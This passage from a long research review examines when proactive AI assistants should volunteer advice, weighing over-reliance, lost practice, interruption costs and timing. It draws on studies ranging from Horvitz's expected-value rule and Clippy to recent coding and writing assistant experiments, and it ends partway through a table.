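She accepts 92% of the advice. If she picks the right category whenever she rejects wrong advice, she gets 76 + 4 = 80 invoices right, the same number as if she had accepted everything. Whether the assistant helped depends on how many she would have got right alone, which the table doesn't show. If she would have got 60 right, she got 20 more with the assistant. If she would have got 85 right, she got five fewer. In that second case, right advice might have prevented ten mistakes she would have made alone, while wrong advice led her to make 15 new ones. Those 15 are cases of over-reliance. The sixteenth piece of wrong advice she accepted did no harm, because she would have got that invoice wrong anyway.

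Acceptance rates also don't measure reliance on an aid's silence, as when students in the flight simulator missed events that their aid failed to announce. And people may accept advice out of habit. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, recognises this risk for approvals, since a user who has to confirm every trivial step may start confirming everything automatically.

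### Offers timed by a model of the user

In *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026) tested software that estimates when a person is struggling and then offers help. They recruited 32 people aged 19 to 43 through a university and gave each of them 80 multiple-choice questions on topics such as how a turbocharger works. Electrodes on two fingers measured skin conductance, which rises with arousal, and the software also tracked how often the mouse hesitated or changed direction. The software estimated mental overload separately from each signal, and if the higher estimate exceeded a threshold, a pop-up asked whether the person wanted help. Anyone who accepted could select part of the question, and a small language model explained it.

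The first 20 questions calibrated the software to each person. The other three blocks of 20 came in random order and differed only in how the threshold moved after each question. A lower threshold made further offers more likely. Under the "aligned" rule, an accepted offer lowered the threshold by 1 if the person then answered correctly and by 2 if not. A declined offer raised it by 4 after a right answer and by 2 after a wrong one. If the software made no offer, a right answer raised the threshold by 1 and a wrong answer lowered it by 4. A second rule reversed all these changes, and a third moved the threshold at random.

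| Rule | Average offers per 20 questions | Offers accepted | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 14.0 | 68% | 62% |
| Random | 11.2 | 44% | 55% |
| Reversed | 11.5 | 39% | 51% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that people accept help more often when it matches their state. However, the rules for offering help produced part of the difference in acceptance. The aligned rule made fewer offers to people who declined them and more to people who accepted, which raised the acceptance rate. The reversed rule did the opposite, so it kept offering help to people who didn't want it. The random rule is a fairer comparison, but it didn't reduce offers to people who declined them either.

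All three blocks used the same sensors, so the experiment tested ways of adjusting the threshold and doesn't show that measuring skin conductance is worthwhile. The aligned rule also required the software to have the correct answers, which a general assistant would rarely have for someone's real work.

The paper's headline improvement of 21 percentage points is the difference between the aligned block and the opening block, in which people got 41% right. Everyone did the opening block first, so practice could explain some of the improvement. The aligned rule beat the other two rules by seven to ten points. The researchers never tested people without help afterwards, so these figures measure assisted performance and don't show whether anyone learned or lost anything.

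In interviews, 22 of the 32 participants favoured having the system start the exchange, while three wanted more control over when help appeared. Thirty said the pop-ups had not disrupted their work. But the study had no version with a help button, so participants could compare the pop-ups only with their experience elsewhere.

### How the habit may grow

Reliance on volunteered advice could grow in four steps:

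1. Early tips prove useful, so the user comes to trust the assistant.
2. Working alone starts to feel like more effort than it is worth.
3. The user pauses at difficult points because she expects help to arrive.
4. As she makes fewer attempts of her own, she has less basis for judging the advice and so questions it less.

There is some evidence that useful help raises trust. Liu and colleagues asked participants to rate, on a five-point scale, how far they believed the system acted in their interest. The average was 3.75 under the aligned rule, 3.41 under the random rule and 3.08 under the reversed rule. The researchers suggest that this trust may in turn increase reliance, but this is conjecture. Because the blocks came in random order, one could test it by checking whether people who started with the aligned rule accepted more offers in later blocks.

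The evidence that unaided work comes to feel harder mostly concerns requested help. Chess students with a help button more than doubled their requests over 12 weeks, and people who lost a chatbot partway through a set of fraction problems skipped more of the remaining ones. In the study of timed offers, one participant found a block with little help stressful, but said of a later block, "I was chilling because I knew the AI would help me anyway". These people may have found unaided work harder than before, or may just have enjoyed the convenience. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by asking people, before and after weeks with an assistant, how much pay they would give up to avoid doing the same task alone.

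Several participants described waiting for help. One "kept waiting for it" in a block where the pop-up often failed to appear, and another was frustrated for the same reason. Someone with a help button can press it instead of waiting, so delay may be a particular drawback of volunteered help. The interviews don't show how long the delays were. The average time per block ranged from 14.6 to 18.4 minutes, with no clear difference between the rules, but those times include reading explanations. A better measure would be how long people sat idle on questions where no offer came, compared with similar questions before they had ever seen the pop-up.

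Other participants accepted help when they already felt sure of the answer. "No matter how sure you are, it's better to be more sure," one said. This makes sense if accepting help carries no penalty and only the score matters. But a person who always checks with the assistant before answering gets little practice at deciding when her own judgement is good enough. Her acceptances also look the same in the records as those of someone who was stuck.

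None of these experiments tested whether people who make fewer attempts become worse at judging advice. To test this, researchers would have to give people an assistant for months, plant wrong tips at the beginning and the end, and compare how many they caught with the results of a group that had worked alone. After clinics introduced AI for colonoscopy, their doctors' detection rates fell when they worked without it, but this doesn't show whether they also became worse at rejecting the AI's mistakes. The question matters because users who can still judge advice will notice when it gets worse and rely on it less, while those who can't may rely on it as much as before.

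Software can also strengthen the habit directly. Under the aligned rule, the threshold for offering help started at 12, and ten accepted offers in a row would have lowered it to 2 or less. It fell faster when the person accepted help and still got the answer wrong, so the software offered help more readily after its help had failed. That may be reasonable in a survey, which aims for accurate answers. A tutor meant to make students independent would need to withdraw help as they improved, even if they kept accepting it.

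### Making people think before they see the advice

If reliance grows because people stop making their own attempts, a designer could require an attempt before showing any advice. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, reports an early test of this idea in decision support. The researchers compared showing people a recommendation and explanation immediately with three designs meant to make them think first, known as cognitive forcing functions. Depending on the design, people had to give their own answer before seeing the recommendation, wait for it, or ask to see it.

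Taken together, these designs significantly reduced over-reliance compared with explanations alone, meaning people were less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong. An explanation may do little for someone who doesn't read it critically, but people who have already given an answer can compare it with the recommendation. People trusted and liked the systems less, however, when the systems helped them perform better. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so the designs may be least helpful to those who most need prompting to think.

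That experiment predates assistants that can discuss and defend their advice. More recent trials of similar designs measured learning rather than resistance to wrong advice, and their results are mixed. A compulsory wait did not help students in the Berlin textbook trial, and giving solutions only on request did not protect the chess students. However, people in Maier and colleagues' fractions experiment benefited from feedback on how they used help.

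The assistant's accuracy also affects the trade-off. If it is wrong on 20 invoices in 100, asking the trainee for her own answer first gives her a chance to catch 20 errors. If it is wrong on only two, she does the same work for a chance to catch two. An employer might reasonably skip the step in that case, but a trainee who wants to learn the categories gets the practice either way. Her first answers would also show how many invoices she would have got right alone, a number missing from the acceptance table.

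Some volunteered advice already comes after the user's first answer. For example, a treasurer has already typed her formula when the assistant comments on it, although she may not have checked it. Autocomplete is harder to fit into this order because it is meant to finish the work before the user does. Showing advice only on request would not help people who haven't noticed a mistake, unless the assistant still alerted them to it and held back only the correction.

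A developer who chose between these designs based on user satisfaction might well reject the effective ones. The 22 people who liked system-initiated help were judging how it felt to use, and nobody had shown them how well they would do without it.

### Reliance that the user would endorse

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document Anthropic uses to shape its models' values, defines acceptable reliance as reliance a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code, for example, might not want to learn how to write it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in their interest.

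OpenAI's 2025 document tells its models to assume by default that a user's long-term goals include learning and self-improvement. In most situations the model should just help with the task, but if a conversation seems to conflict with the user's goals, it should say so briefly and then respect the user's decision. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the guidance around five values, including human agency, in a revision announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

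These documents describe intentions, and both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as intended. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) cites the company's commitment to optimise responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. It also explains that the Spec covers the model and not the entire product. This could leave a gap for proactive assistants, because product settings could determine how often the assistant looks at the screen and how readily it speaks. Those settings may affect reliance as much as the wording of any message.

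What a person would endorse on reflection is a demanding standard, because it can differ from what the person does, as it did for the chess students who kept pressing a button they thought was bad for them. The standard is even harder to apply when the user never asked for anything. A request is evidence of which part of the work a person wants to hand over. Without one, the assistant has only the work to go on, and a volunteer treasurer and an accounting student might type the same formula. As a compromise for programming, Askell and colleagues suggest that if Claude notices other bugs while fixing the one it was asked about, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. This leaves the user free to fix them, but it doesn't help a student who wants to learn to find bugs, because Claude has already found them.

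A person might also endorse every tip and still regret their combined effect. The treasurer would probably be glad of each correct alert because it prevents a mistake in the accounts. If 200 alerts leave her unable to check a sheet alone, she may wish she had received fewer, but she never had to decide about all 200 together. She is even less likely to have decided about the assistant's silence, because she never accepts or declines it.

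Reliance can also distort how a user reflects on it, because a treasurer who judges the assistant's alerts by her finished accounts has little reason to object to them. To judge them properly, she would need to know how well she does without them. With her agreement, the assistant could occasionally hold back its alerts on a low-stakes sheet until she said she had finished, then show her which errors she had caught and which she had missed. She could then decide whether she still wanted the alerts, knowing whether they had weakened her own ability to find errors.

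## Deciding whether an interruption is worth its cost

Even a treasurer who wants alerts won't want one about every cell that might contain a mistake. Her assistant has to weigh what she gains from a tip she needs against what she loses from one she doesn't. Researchers have been formulating this tradeoff as a calculation since the 1990s, but most of their calculations leave out the effect on the user's skill, and including it can reverse the decision about whether to interrupt. The evidence comes from office software, simulations, chess and driving, and nearly all of it concerns help the user didn't ask for.

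### The expected-value rule

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper by the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, describes how to calculate whether an interruption is worthwhile. Its example is LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. Opening the calendar saved several steps if the user wanted to schedule one, but got in the way if they didn't.

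The same reasoning applies to the treasurer. Suppose her assistant is sure that B14 leaves out December by mistake, but doesn't know whether she will notice before she sends out the accounts. Let *p* be the probability that she won't notice and so needs help. Each of the four possible outcomes has a utility, a number that measures how good it is for her.

| | She needs help (probability *p*) | She doesn't (probability 1 − *p*) |
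|---|---|---|
| Assistant speaks | *U*₁ | *U*₂ |
| Assistant waits | *U*₃ | *U*₄ |

The expected utility of speaking is *pU*₁ + (1 − *p*)*U*₂, and that of waiting is *pU*₃ + (1 − *p*)*U*₄. Let *b* = *U*₁ − *U*₃, the gain from speaking when she needs help, and *c* = *U*₄ − *U*₂, the loss from speaking when she doesn't. Speaking is then better by *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*, which is positive when

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

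If a tip saves a user six minutes when she needs it and wastes two when she doesn't, interrupting her saves time on average only if the probability *p* that she needs it is above 2/(6 + 2), or 0.25. At *p* = 0.4, interrupting saves her an average of 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 minutes. At *p* = 0.2, it wastes an average of 0.4 minutes.

The threshold rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted tip is then more disruptive, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because going without help then does more harm. The harm from an unwanted tip, *c*, can be large enough that even a high-quality answer has negative net utility at the wrong time, as *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) puts it.

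### Asking before acting

LookOut could also ask whether the user wanted help. Asking is usually less annoying than an unwanted action, but slower than acting immediately when the user does want help. Suppose asking saves the treasurer five minutes if she needs help and wastes one minute if she doesn't, while an immediate tip saves six minutes or wastes two. If *p* is the probability that she needs help, asking saves an average of 5*p* − (1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 1 minutes compared with waiting, and telling her outright saves 8*p* − 2. The best choice is to wait when *p* is below 0.17, ask when it is between 0.17 and 0.50, and tell her when it is higher.

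With these numbers, the option to ask makes the assistant less likely to give a tip without permission, but more likely to interrupt. At *p* = 0.2, for example, it asks, when without that option it would stay silent. Asking would never be the best choice if the question were nearly as distracting as the tip, for instance if an unneeded question wasted 1.8 minutes instead of one.

LookOut's users could enter their own utilities, or skip the calculation and set the two thresholds directly. They could also choose a manual mode in which LookOut acted only when they clicked its icon.

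### What Lumière inferred and what reached Clippy

The rule requires an estimate of *p*, which was the subject of Lumière, the research that Clippy drew on. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013; first presented in 1998) describes how the team began by testing whether people could judge when a user needed help. Excel experts in a separate room watched users' screens and typed advice, which the users believed came from an experimental help system.

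The experts could work out what users were trying to do, but they were usually uncertain. Their bad advice set users back, because users took it seriously and began trying out whatever feature the expert had mentioned. The expert took this as a sign that they had guessed correctly and gave more advice in the same direction. With experience, the experts became more cautious and began sentences with "if you are trying to".

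The team then built a prototype that monitored Excel for signs of trouble, such as searching through several menus, pausing after a burst of activity, or undoing an action. It used these signs and the user's skill level to estimate how likely the user was to have each of about 40 needs and, separately, how likely they were to welcome help at that moment. In one demonstration, the prototype offered help after a user searched several menus, selected the whole spreadsheet and paused. It made little use of what the spreadsheet meant, so it could have detected the treasurer's hesitation but not the missing December.

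Help appeared when the estimate passed a threshold the user set with a slider from "bother me less" to "bother me more". The user could keep typing while the help window was open, and it disappeared with a short apology if ignored.

Microsoft built little of this into Clippy, the Office Assistant. Clippy could recognise thousands of goals in each Office application, but it kept no lasting record of the user's skill and considered only their most recent actions. Its probabilistic model ran only when the user asked for help. According to Horvitz in *Lumiere Project*, a "relatively simple rule-based system" produced the unrequested tips, and the researchers worried beforehand that it would distract people. Microsoft didn't use the expected-value rule to decide when Clippy should interrupt, so Clippy's unpopularity is not evidence against the rule, though users might have disliked the prototype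 too.

### Adding the cost of lost practice

The six minutes and two minutes in the example cover only the current task. An accounting student also loses practice when she gets an unneeded tip, because she would have found the error herself. If that practice is worth four minutes to her, *c* rises from 2 to 6. A needed tip that reveals the answer can also take practice away from her, because she might have learned something from struggling with the formula even if she had failed. If that is worth three minutes, *b* falls from 6 to 3.

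| What the calculation includes | *b* | *c* | Speak when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on this task | 6 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Time, and practice lost to unneeded tips | 6 | 6 | 0.50 |
| Time, and practice lost to both unneeded and needed tips | 3 | 6 | 0.67 |

At *p* = 0.4, a tip that gains the treasurer 1.2 minutes sets the student back the equivalent of 2.4 minutes. If a needed tip deprived her of practice worth six minutes or more, no value of *p* would justify giving it. But a tip may also teach something, which would lower the threshold. If a needed tip taught the student a lesson worth three minutes instead of depriving her of practice worth three, *b* would be 9 and the threshold would fall from 0.67 to 0.40.

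These values are invented, and in practice each tip may not harm skill by the same amount. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, studied people solving logic problems with AI help on request. Heavy users ended up less skilled than comparable peers, while light users did about as well as matched people who didn't use AI. Heavy users may have differed in ways the matching missed. But if the pattern is causal, the first few tips do almost no harm and later ones do more, so an assistant would need to track how much help it had already given.

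### Methods that look further ahead

Three recent methods factor in what happens after the assistant speaks. They define a good outcome differently, and only one gives any value to what people can do without help.

Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, try to maximise the number of correct decisions a person makes over time. They simulate someone who faces familiar and unfamiliar situations and has an AI adviser that is never wrong. Each time the advice is redundant, the person's probability of following later advice falls by 30%. After five redundant tips in a row, it has dropped from 100% to about 17%. The person gets only 30% of unfamiliar decisions right alone, and advice at that point would raise their accuracy to just 42%. Useful advice and the person's own mistakes both restore their attention to the adviser.

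The researchers' policy withholds advice in familiar situations so that the person will listen to it in unfamiliar ones. In one simulated run of 100 decisions, the person was right 91% of the time under this policy, 85% with constant advice and 77% with none. When situations changed at random, the advantage over constant advice shrank to three points (86.6% against 83.6%).

The study used only a simulated person, whose unaided ability never changes, so the model can't represent lost skill. The policy preserves the person's willingness to listen to the AI, but it may work against learning. If the person gets only 80% of familiar decisions right, the best policy is to advise them every time, although a learner with that accuracy might be better off practising without advice.

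*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) describes a chess assistant that intervenes to maximise the expected result of the current game. A chess engine's best move may need a precise follow-up that an amateur won't find, so the researchers trained a model on 256 million positions from online games to predict how players of a given rating continue and how their games end. The assistant replaces a player's move when the change would most improve the expected result, assuming the player then continues at their usual level. By the same logic, an assistant might suggest a plain formula to the treasurer instead of a cleverer one she couldn't repair next month.

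In simulations with a single intervention, these tailored moves won over 2% more often than the engine's choices for near-beginners rated 800, but only about 0.3% more often for experts rated 2400. Twenty players then played 600 games from positions where the researchers' model predicted a difference of at least 20%. Each game began just after a move typical of the player, the engine's move or the tailored move. Players rated below 2000 did significantly better after the tailored move, while stronger players did about equally well after the tailored move and the engine's.

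Players could not reject a move, and the experiment measured only game results. Narayanan and colleagues leave the effect on learning to future work. Like the simulated adviser, their method treats the person's ability as fixed.

*Proximal State Nudging* (Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) does include learning. Its software shares control of a vehicle with a learner and chooses actions by a score that gives equal weight to success at the task and to how "learnable" the resulting situations are. The researchers estimate learnability as the difference between how well the learner would do from that point with help and without it. A situation scores low on learnability if the learner has already mastered it or if it is too hard even with help.

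After tests with simulated learners, researchers recruited 60 people for two driving-simulator experiments, one on racing and one on parallel parking. Each experiment had three groups of ten. One group practised with the new method, one with ordinary shared control, in which software supplied 80% of the steering and pedal input, and one alone. Everyone drove without help before and after practising, so the experiments measured human learning as well as assisted performance.

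In racing, people who had used the new method improved their unaided lap times about five times as much as those who had used ordinary shared control. People who practised alone improved their lap times the most, but they had about twice as many collisions during practice as those who used the new method, and they did worse on smooth control and similarity to an expert's driving. In parking, the new method's advantage was clearest when people started from an angle they had not practised.

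Each person took part for about an hour and practised for only two laps or four parking attempts, so the results don't show whether the skills lasted. Taking over part of the steering is also very different from volunteering a tip about a formula. The racing result gives little reason to prefer assistance to practising alone when someone can practise safely, as a student can on a copy of a spreadsheet.

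The learnability score closely resembles *b* in Horvitz's rule, since both measure how much better a person would do with help. A large difference is a reason to step in under Horvitz's rule, but Srivastava and colleagues take it as a sign that the person has something to learn. Their algorithm steers the learner towards such situations and then reduces its help. If they are right, an assistant that maximises immediate results will tend to step in where practice is most valuable.

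### Estimating need from a screen

Better AI models are more likely to recognise that B14 is wrong, but *p* depends on whether the treasurer would notice, which is much harder to tell from her screen. Even Maniktala and colleagues' predictor for logic students, trained on hundreds of earlier attempts, was right about only 62% of the steps it flagged. That would justify a tip at a threshold of 0.25 or 0.50, but not at 0.67.

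Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, estimate both the probability that a user needs help and the probability that they would accept it. Their system speaks when the probability of acceptance exceeds *c* / (*c* + *p*<sub>need</sub> × *b*). With *b* = 6 and *c* = 2, this threshold is 25% if the user is certain to need help and 40% if the probability of need is one half.

They tested it on 233 recorded sequences of coding, writing and everyday computer use. With a model's raw probabilities, this threshold scored 70, against 81 for speaking whenever the estimate passed 0.5, on a scale that rewards both catching the moments when help is needed and avoiding false alarms. It beat fixed thresholds only after the researchers had trained the model to give more accurate probabilities. Even then, about 23% of the model's interventions were false alarms, compared with over 50% for older general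 models such as GPT-4o. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and Gerstenberg) also finds that language models step in more often and earlier than people do.

Fu and colleagues used other language models, rather than users, to judge whether each intervention was welcome. On a sample, these judgments matched those of human judges 89% of the time. When the system considered only whether users would accept help, and not whether they needed it, false alarms rose to 62.5%. Fu and colleagues attribute this to people accepting helpful suggestions that come at the wrong time.

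In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) built the expected-value rule into Gumbo, an assistant that reads screenshots. A language model estimates how likely a suggestion is to be useful, how much it would help, and how bad it would be to make a useless suggestion or withhold a useful one. Too many suggestions still passed the test because Gumbo applied the rule to each one separately, so the researchers limited it to one suggestion a minute.

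The confidence estimates of Gumbo's underlying model were fairly reliable. When the model drew conclusions about 18 people from their email, they rated 76% of the conclusions accurate, and 100% of those with the highest confidence estimates. But inferring that someone is preparing a club's accounts is easier than predicting that she will overlook a particular mistake in them.

### A cost that leaves no record

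LookOut learned from its users by recording whether they opened their calendar after reading a message. Lost practice produces no comparable signal during the session, so an assistant that learns from user reactions when to interrupt will in effect give practice no value. Fu and colleagues likewise count only the harm from false alarms and missed help.

Under this rule, lost skill can count as a benefit. Suppose that without alerts the treasurer would miss 40% of her errors now, and 60% after a year of receiving them. With *b* = 6 and *c* = 2, the calculated value of each alert rises from 1.2 minutes to 2.8 because she has become worse at finding errors.

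If the assistant occasionally turned off alerts for a sheet, it could estimate *p* directly and might detect the decline. But if she missed 8 of 20 errors at the start of the year and 12 of 20 at the end, the difference could still be due to chance, and a careful user might take years to make enough errors for a firmer answer.

### When the assistant has the wrong goal

Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2025) object in *Knowing Isn't Understanding* that such calculations assume a well-defined task. An assistant can be uncertain which of several goals a user has, but it can't assign a probability to a goal it hasn't considered. Its confidence therefore shows only that one explanation fits better than the others it considered. For example, the treasurer may have left out December on purpose because the club's financial year ends in November. An assistant could be 95% sure that she will overlook the "error"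 without having considered that it might not be one.

Asking the treasurer might help, but the assistant's questions also depend on how it already understands the task. "What period should this total cover?" would reveal the misunderstanding more readily than "Shall I correct the range?" Kaur and colleagues accept that timing and disruption matter, and add that an assistant should keep its interventions easy to reverse when it understands little, and hold back when it sees signs that it has misunderstood. They offer no formula or experiment, so a designer would still have to decide how much understanding is enough. By their standard, an alert would be a sensible choice and silently changing the formula would not, because the treasurer can ignore an alert if December doesn't belong in the total.

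A simpler unknown is whether the user wants to learn. The threshold for speaking is 0.25 for the treasurer and 0.67 for the accounting student, even if their screens are identical. At *p* = 0.5, a tip that reveals the answer is worth two minutes to the treasurer and sets the student back the equivalent of 1.5. If the assistant thinks the two cases equally likely, speaking gains 0.25 minutes on average, so under the rule it should speak. If it knew which user it had, it would speak only to the treasurer, and the average gain would be one minute. Knowing would therefore add 0.75 minutes per tip, or 75 minutes over 100 such tips, which would easily justify asking the user once whether she wants to get better at spreadsheets.

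## The right moment to interrupt

How much an unneeded tip disrupts someone's work also depends on when it arrives. If an alert appears while the treasurer is adding up figures in her head, she may have to start again, but if it appears a minute later, after she has saved the sheet, she loses only the time it takes to read it. The evidence on timing comes from laboratory experiments with pop-up windows and from studies of unsolicited help in programming and writing.

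### What an interruption costs

Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, measured the effects of interruptions on 50 people doing computer tasks of about half a minute each, such as adding four numbers or answering questions about a passage. For two of every three tasks, a window with an unrelated job, such as choosing a headline for a news item, covered the work. The window appeared halfway through the task for half the participants and between tasks for the rest.

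People in the first group took 3% to 27% longer on interrupted tasks than on similar uninterrupted ones, not counting the time they spent on the window. The adding task, which participants rated hardest, took 39 seconds instead of 32. When the window appeared between tasks, it did not detectably slow people down.

The first group also made about two mistakes per ten tasks, compared with one in the second group. They made just as many on the tasks without a window, so the interruptions did not cause the mistakes directly. Bailey and Konstan suggest that people held back some attention because they expected another interruption. If so, an assistant that often interrupts people mid-task could make their work worse even while it is silent.

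One explanation for why interruptions disrupt people less between tasks is that a task occupies memory and attention until the person finishes it. Someone adding a column of numbers has to remember a carried digit and their place, but can forget both after typing the total. Interruptions can also make people forget what they were trying to do. Cutrell, Czerwinski and Horvitz found that people were more likely to forget what they were searching for when an instant message arrived early in the search.

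Tasks also contain smaller boundaries. In *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey had 25 people watch recordings of computer tasks and mark where one step ended and the next began. They then interrupted 16 others with a pop-up between steps, during a step or at random. Interruptions during a step were more annoying and frustrating, but the total time and the time people took to return to their work did not differ detectably. Some of the annoyance may have come from the pop-up covering a video participants were trying to watch.

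Interruptions may be far more disruptive in real work, where people have more to keep in mind. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which programmers needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes while working on a system's architecture or security. It also cites a study of 17 developers in which self-interruptions could be more disruptive than external ones. A programmer who stops to ask a chatbot interrupts herself, so an unsolicited tip sometimes replaces a self-interruption with an external one.

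The laboratory pop-ups were unrelated to people's work. *Effects of Instant Messaging Interruptions on Computing Tasks* (2000) reports that people dealt with messages relevant to their task faster and returned to work sooner, so an alert about cell B14 should delay the treasurer less than a news quiz. In that study, interruptions delayed people most during the "evaluation phase", when they judge the results of their work. A good boundary therefore probably comes after the treasurer has looked over her total, rather than the instant she types the formula.

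### Signals an assistant can use

An assistant can't observe how much a person is holding in mind, so it has to rely on events it can detect.

| Signal | In the treasurer's case | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A pause | She has not typed for 30 seconds | Whether she is stuck, thinking or on the phone |
| A visible error | The total leaves out December | Whether she meant to, or is about to fix it |
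| A finished step | She saves the sheet | Whether she needs any help |
| A fixed schedule | Ten minutes have passed | Both whether she is busy and whether she needs help |

Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, compared several signals for when to offer a suggestion, over a week with 16 employees of a software company. When their AI writing assistant had a suggestion, a small tag appeared beside the text and faded after 15 seconds if the writer did not click it. Writers ignored 64% of the tags that followed a five-second pause and 56% of those that followed a finished sentence. They ignored only 35% of the tags that appeared after they selected some text and waited, but selecting text is already close to asking for help.

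Participants said that a pause could mean they were stuck or that they were working out what to write next. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an assistant should use such events to decide when to check the draft, and use the draft's content to decide whether to comment. Their software already did this, with a language model checking the draft at each of these moments for conditions the writer had set, such as a claim that lacked evidence. People still ignored most of the tags that appeared after pauses, so checking the draft did not remove the ambiguity.

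Waiting longer may not reveal whether someone is stuck or thinking, because the hardest thinking can produce the longest pauses. *FLUID* (2026) describes a system that gives spoken guidance during hands-on tasks. Like Kotalwar and colleagues' calculus tutor, it treats mistakes and stalls differently. It can correct a significant mistake once it detects one, but helps with a stall only if the signs of being stuck persist.

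A very short pause can be useful even when it shows only that a programmer has stopped typing and could read a line of code. Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions*, studied an autocomplete tool with nine experienced programmers. The programmers accepted 4.9% of suggestions that appeared without delay, 15.4% after a fixed delay and 18.6% when the delay varied between 0.8 and 1.6 seconds. The share they rejected without reading fell from 8.3% to 0.36%. They used the three versions one after another, so some of the improvement may have come from growing used to the tool.

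The variable delay became shorter as people accepted more suggestions. The difference was only about half a second, but a tutor that timed its hints by the same rule would give the most reliant students the least time to think.

### Programming with an assistant that speaks first

In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), Pu, Lazaro and colleagues tested six triggers for proactive help in a code editor. Eighteen computer science students each wrote three small Python programs, such as an event scheduler, using a different version of the assistant each time. All three versions ran on GPT-4, an OpenAI model now several generations old.

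| Version | What it did | Time to interpret each response | Felt disruptive (1–7) | Aware of the AI's actions (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptOnly | Responded to messages and code comments | 34.5 seconds | 1.6 | 6.6 |
| CodeGhost | Also volunteered messages and edited the code | 19.8 seconds | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Codellaborator | Did the same, with a visible cursor for the AI and chats attached to lines of code | 18.7 seconds | 3.8 | 5.4 |

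The paper reports that proactive help made people more efficient, based on how long they took to interpret each response and what they said in interviews. However, they took just under 17 minutes on average to finish a program, with no significant difference between the versions. Faster interpretation could mean that the unsolicited messages were more relevant, or that people examined them less carefully. The visible cursor seemed to make the AI less disruptive, but the difference between 4.6 and 3.8 could be due to chance.

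Of the 398 times the assistant intervened unprompted, people used the help 53% of the time and ignored or missed it 35% of the time. The other 12% of interventions disrupted their work. People responded most often after pasting in several lines (73%), writing a comment (69%) or running the program (67%). The assistant intervened most often when someone finished a block of code, but people ignored about half of those messages, many of which only acknowledged the work and offered more help. An assistant shouldn't interrupt just because someone has finished a step, unless it has something to add.

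Pauses were a poor time to interrupt. The assistant interrupted after 30 seconds of inactivity, on the theory that an idle programmer has attention to spare, but participants said they were usually thinking through a design or a problem at those moments. They preferred to try solving the problem first and ask for help if they failed.

Pu and colleagues also report that more disruptions occurred while people were implementing their plans than during any other activity, but this stage accounted for 33% of disruptions and 38% of all exchanges with the AI, so it was not unusually prone to disruption. Disruptions were unusually rare during debugging, which accounted for 26% of exchanges but only 7% of disruptions. A programmer whose program has just failed already knows that something is wrong, so a message about the failure replaces little of her own checking, although it may still replace her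 search for the cause.

In interviews, half the participants described relying on the AI to write code while they reviewed it. One said that "the more proactivity there was, the less ownership I felt", and several worried that they no longer understood the program. Another did not mind, because in industry many people rewrite each other's code. Pu and colleagues did not test participants' understanding, which they could have done by asking them to modify their finished programs without AI.

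### How often to make suggestions

In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had 65 students program for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with a proactive one, in random order. They also randomly assigned each student to one of three versions of the proactive assistant. All three versions could make suggestions when the student stopped typing, subject to a minimum wait, and immediately after a program produced an error.

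| Proactive version | Minimum wait | Suggestions at a time | Increase in tests passed, compared with ordinary chat | Students who preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 20 seconds | 3 | 18% | 90% |
| Suggestions with a preview of the edit | 20 seconds | 3 | 12% | 80% |
| Persistent suggestions | 5 seconds | 5 | 12% | 47% |

The students' programs passed more tests with every proactive version than with the ordinary assistant. But the ordinary assistant had no access to their code, so students had to copy or describe it. The improvement may have come from giving the AI access to the code rather than from having it offer help unprompted. In Kotalwar and colleagues' calculus experiment, where two of the tutors had the same view of the page, unprompted help had no detectable effect on scores.

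The persistent version halved the share of students who preferred the proactive assistant, and many called that version distracting or annoying. Students did not clearly pass fewer tests with it, since the differences between the three versions were small compared with the uncertainty in each figure. An employer who measured only finished work would have had little reason to make it interrupt less often.

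Frequency may not be the only reason students disliked the faster version. Chen and colleagues also removed some of the instructions that guided the model, which may have made its suggestions worse. Students opened more suggestions per task than with the slower version (9.5 against 6.4) but copied fewer into their code (2.1 against 3.1), although these differences could be due to chance. To isolate the effect of frequency, the researchers would have had to change only the waiting time.

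### After a commit and in the middle of a task

Professional developers working on their own projects have clearer boundaries between pieces of work than students in a 20-minute session. They usually "commit" each piece when they finish it, which records the changes in the project's history. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) followed 15 developers for five working days as they used an assistant that offered to suggest code improvements in the editor Fleet. Some of the researchers work at JetBrains, which makes Fleet.

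| When the assistant offered help | Offers | Developer engaged |
|---|---|---|
| After a commit | 155 | 52% |
| After the developer gave the AI an unclear instruction | 35 | 46% |
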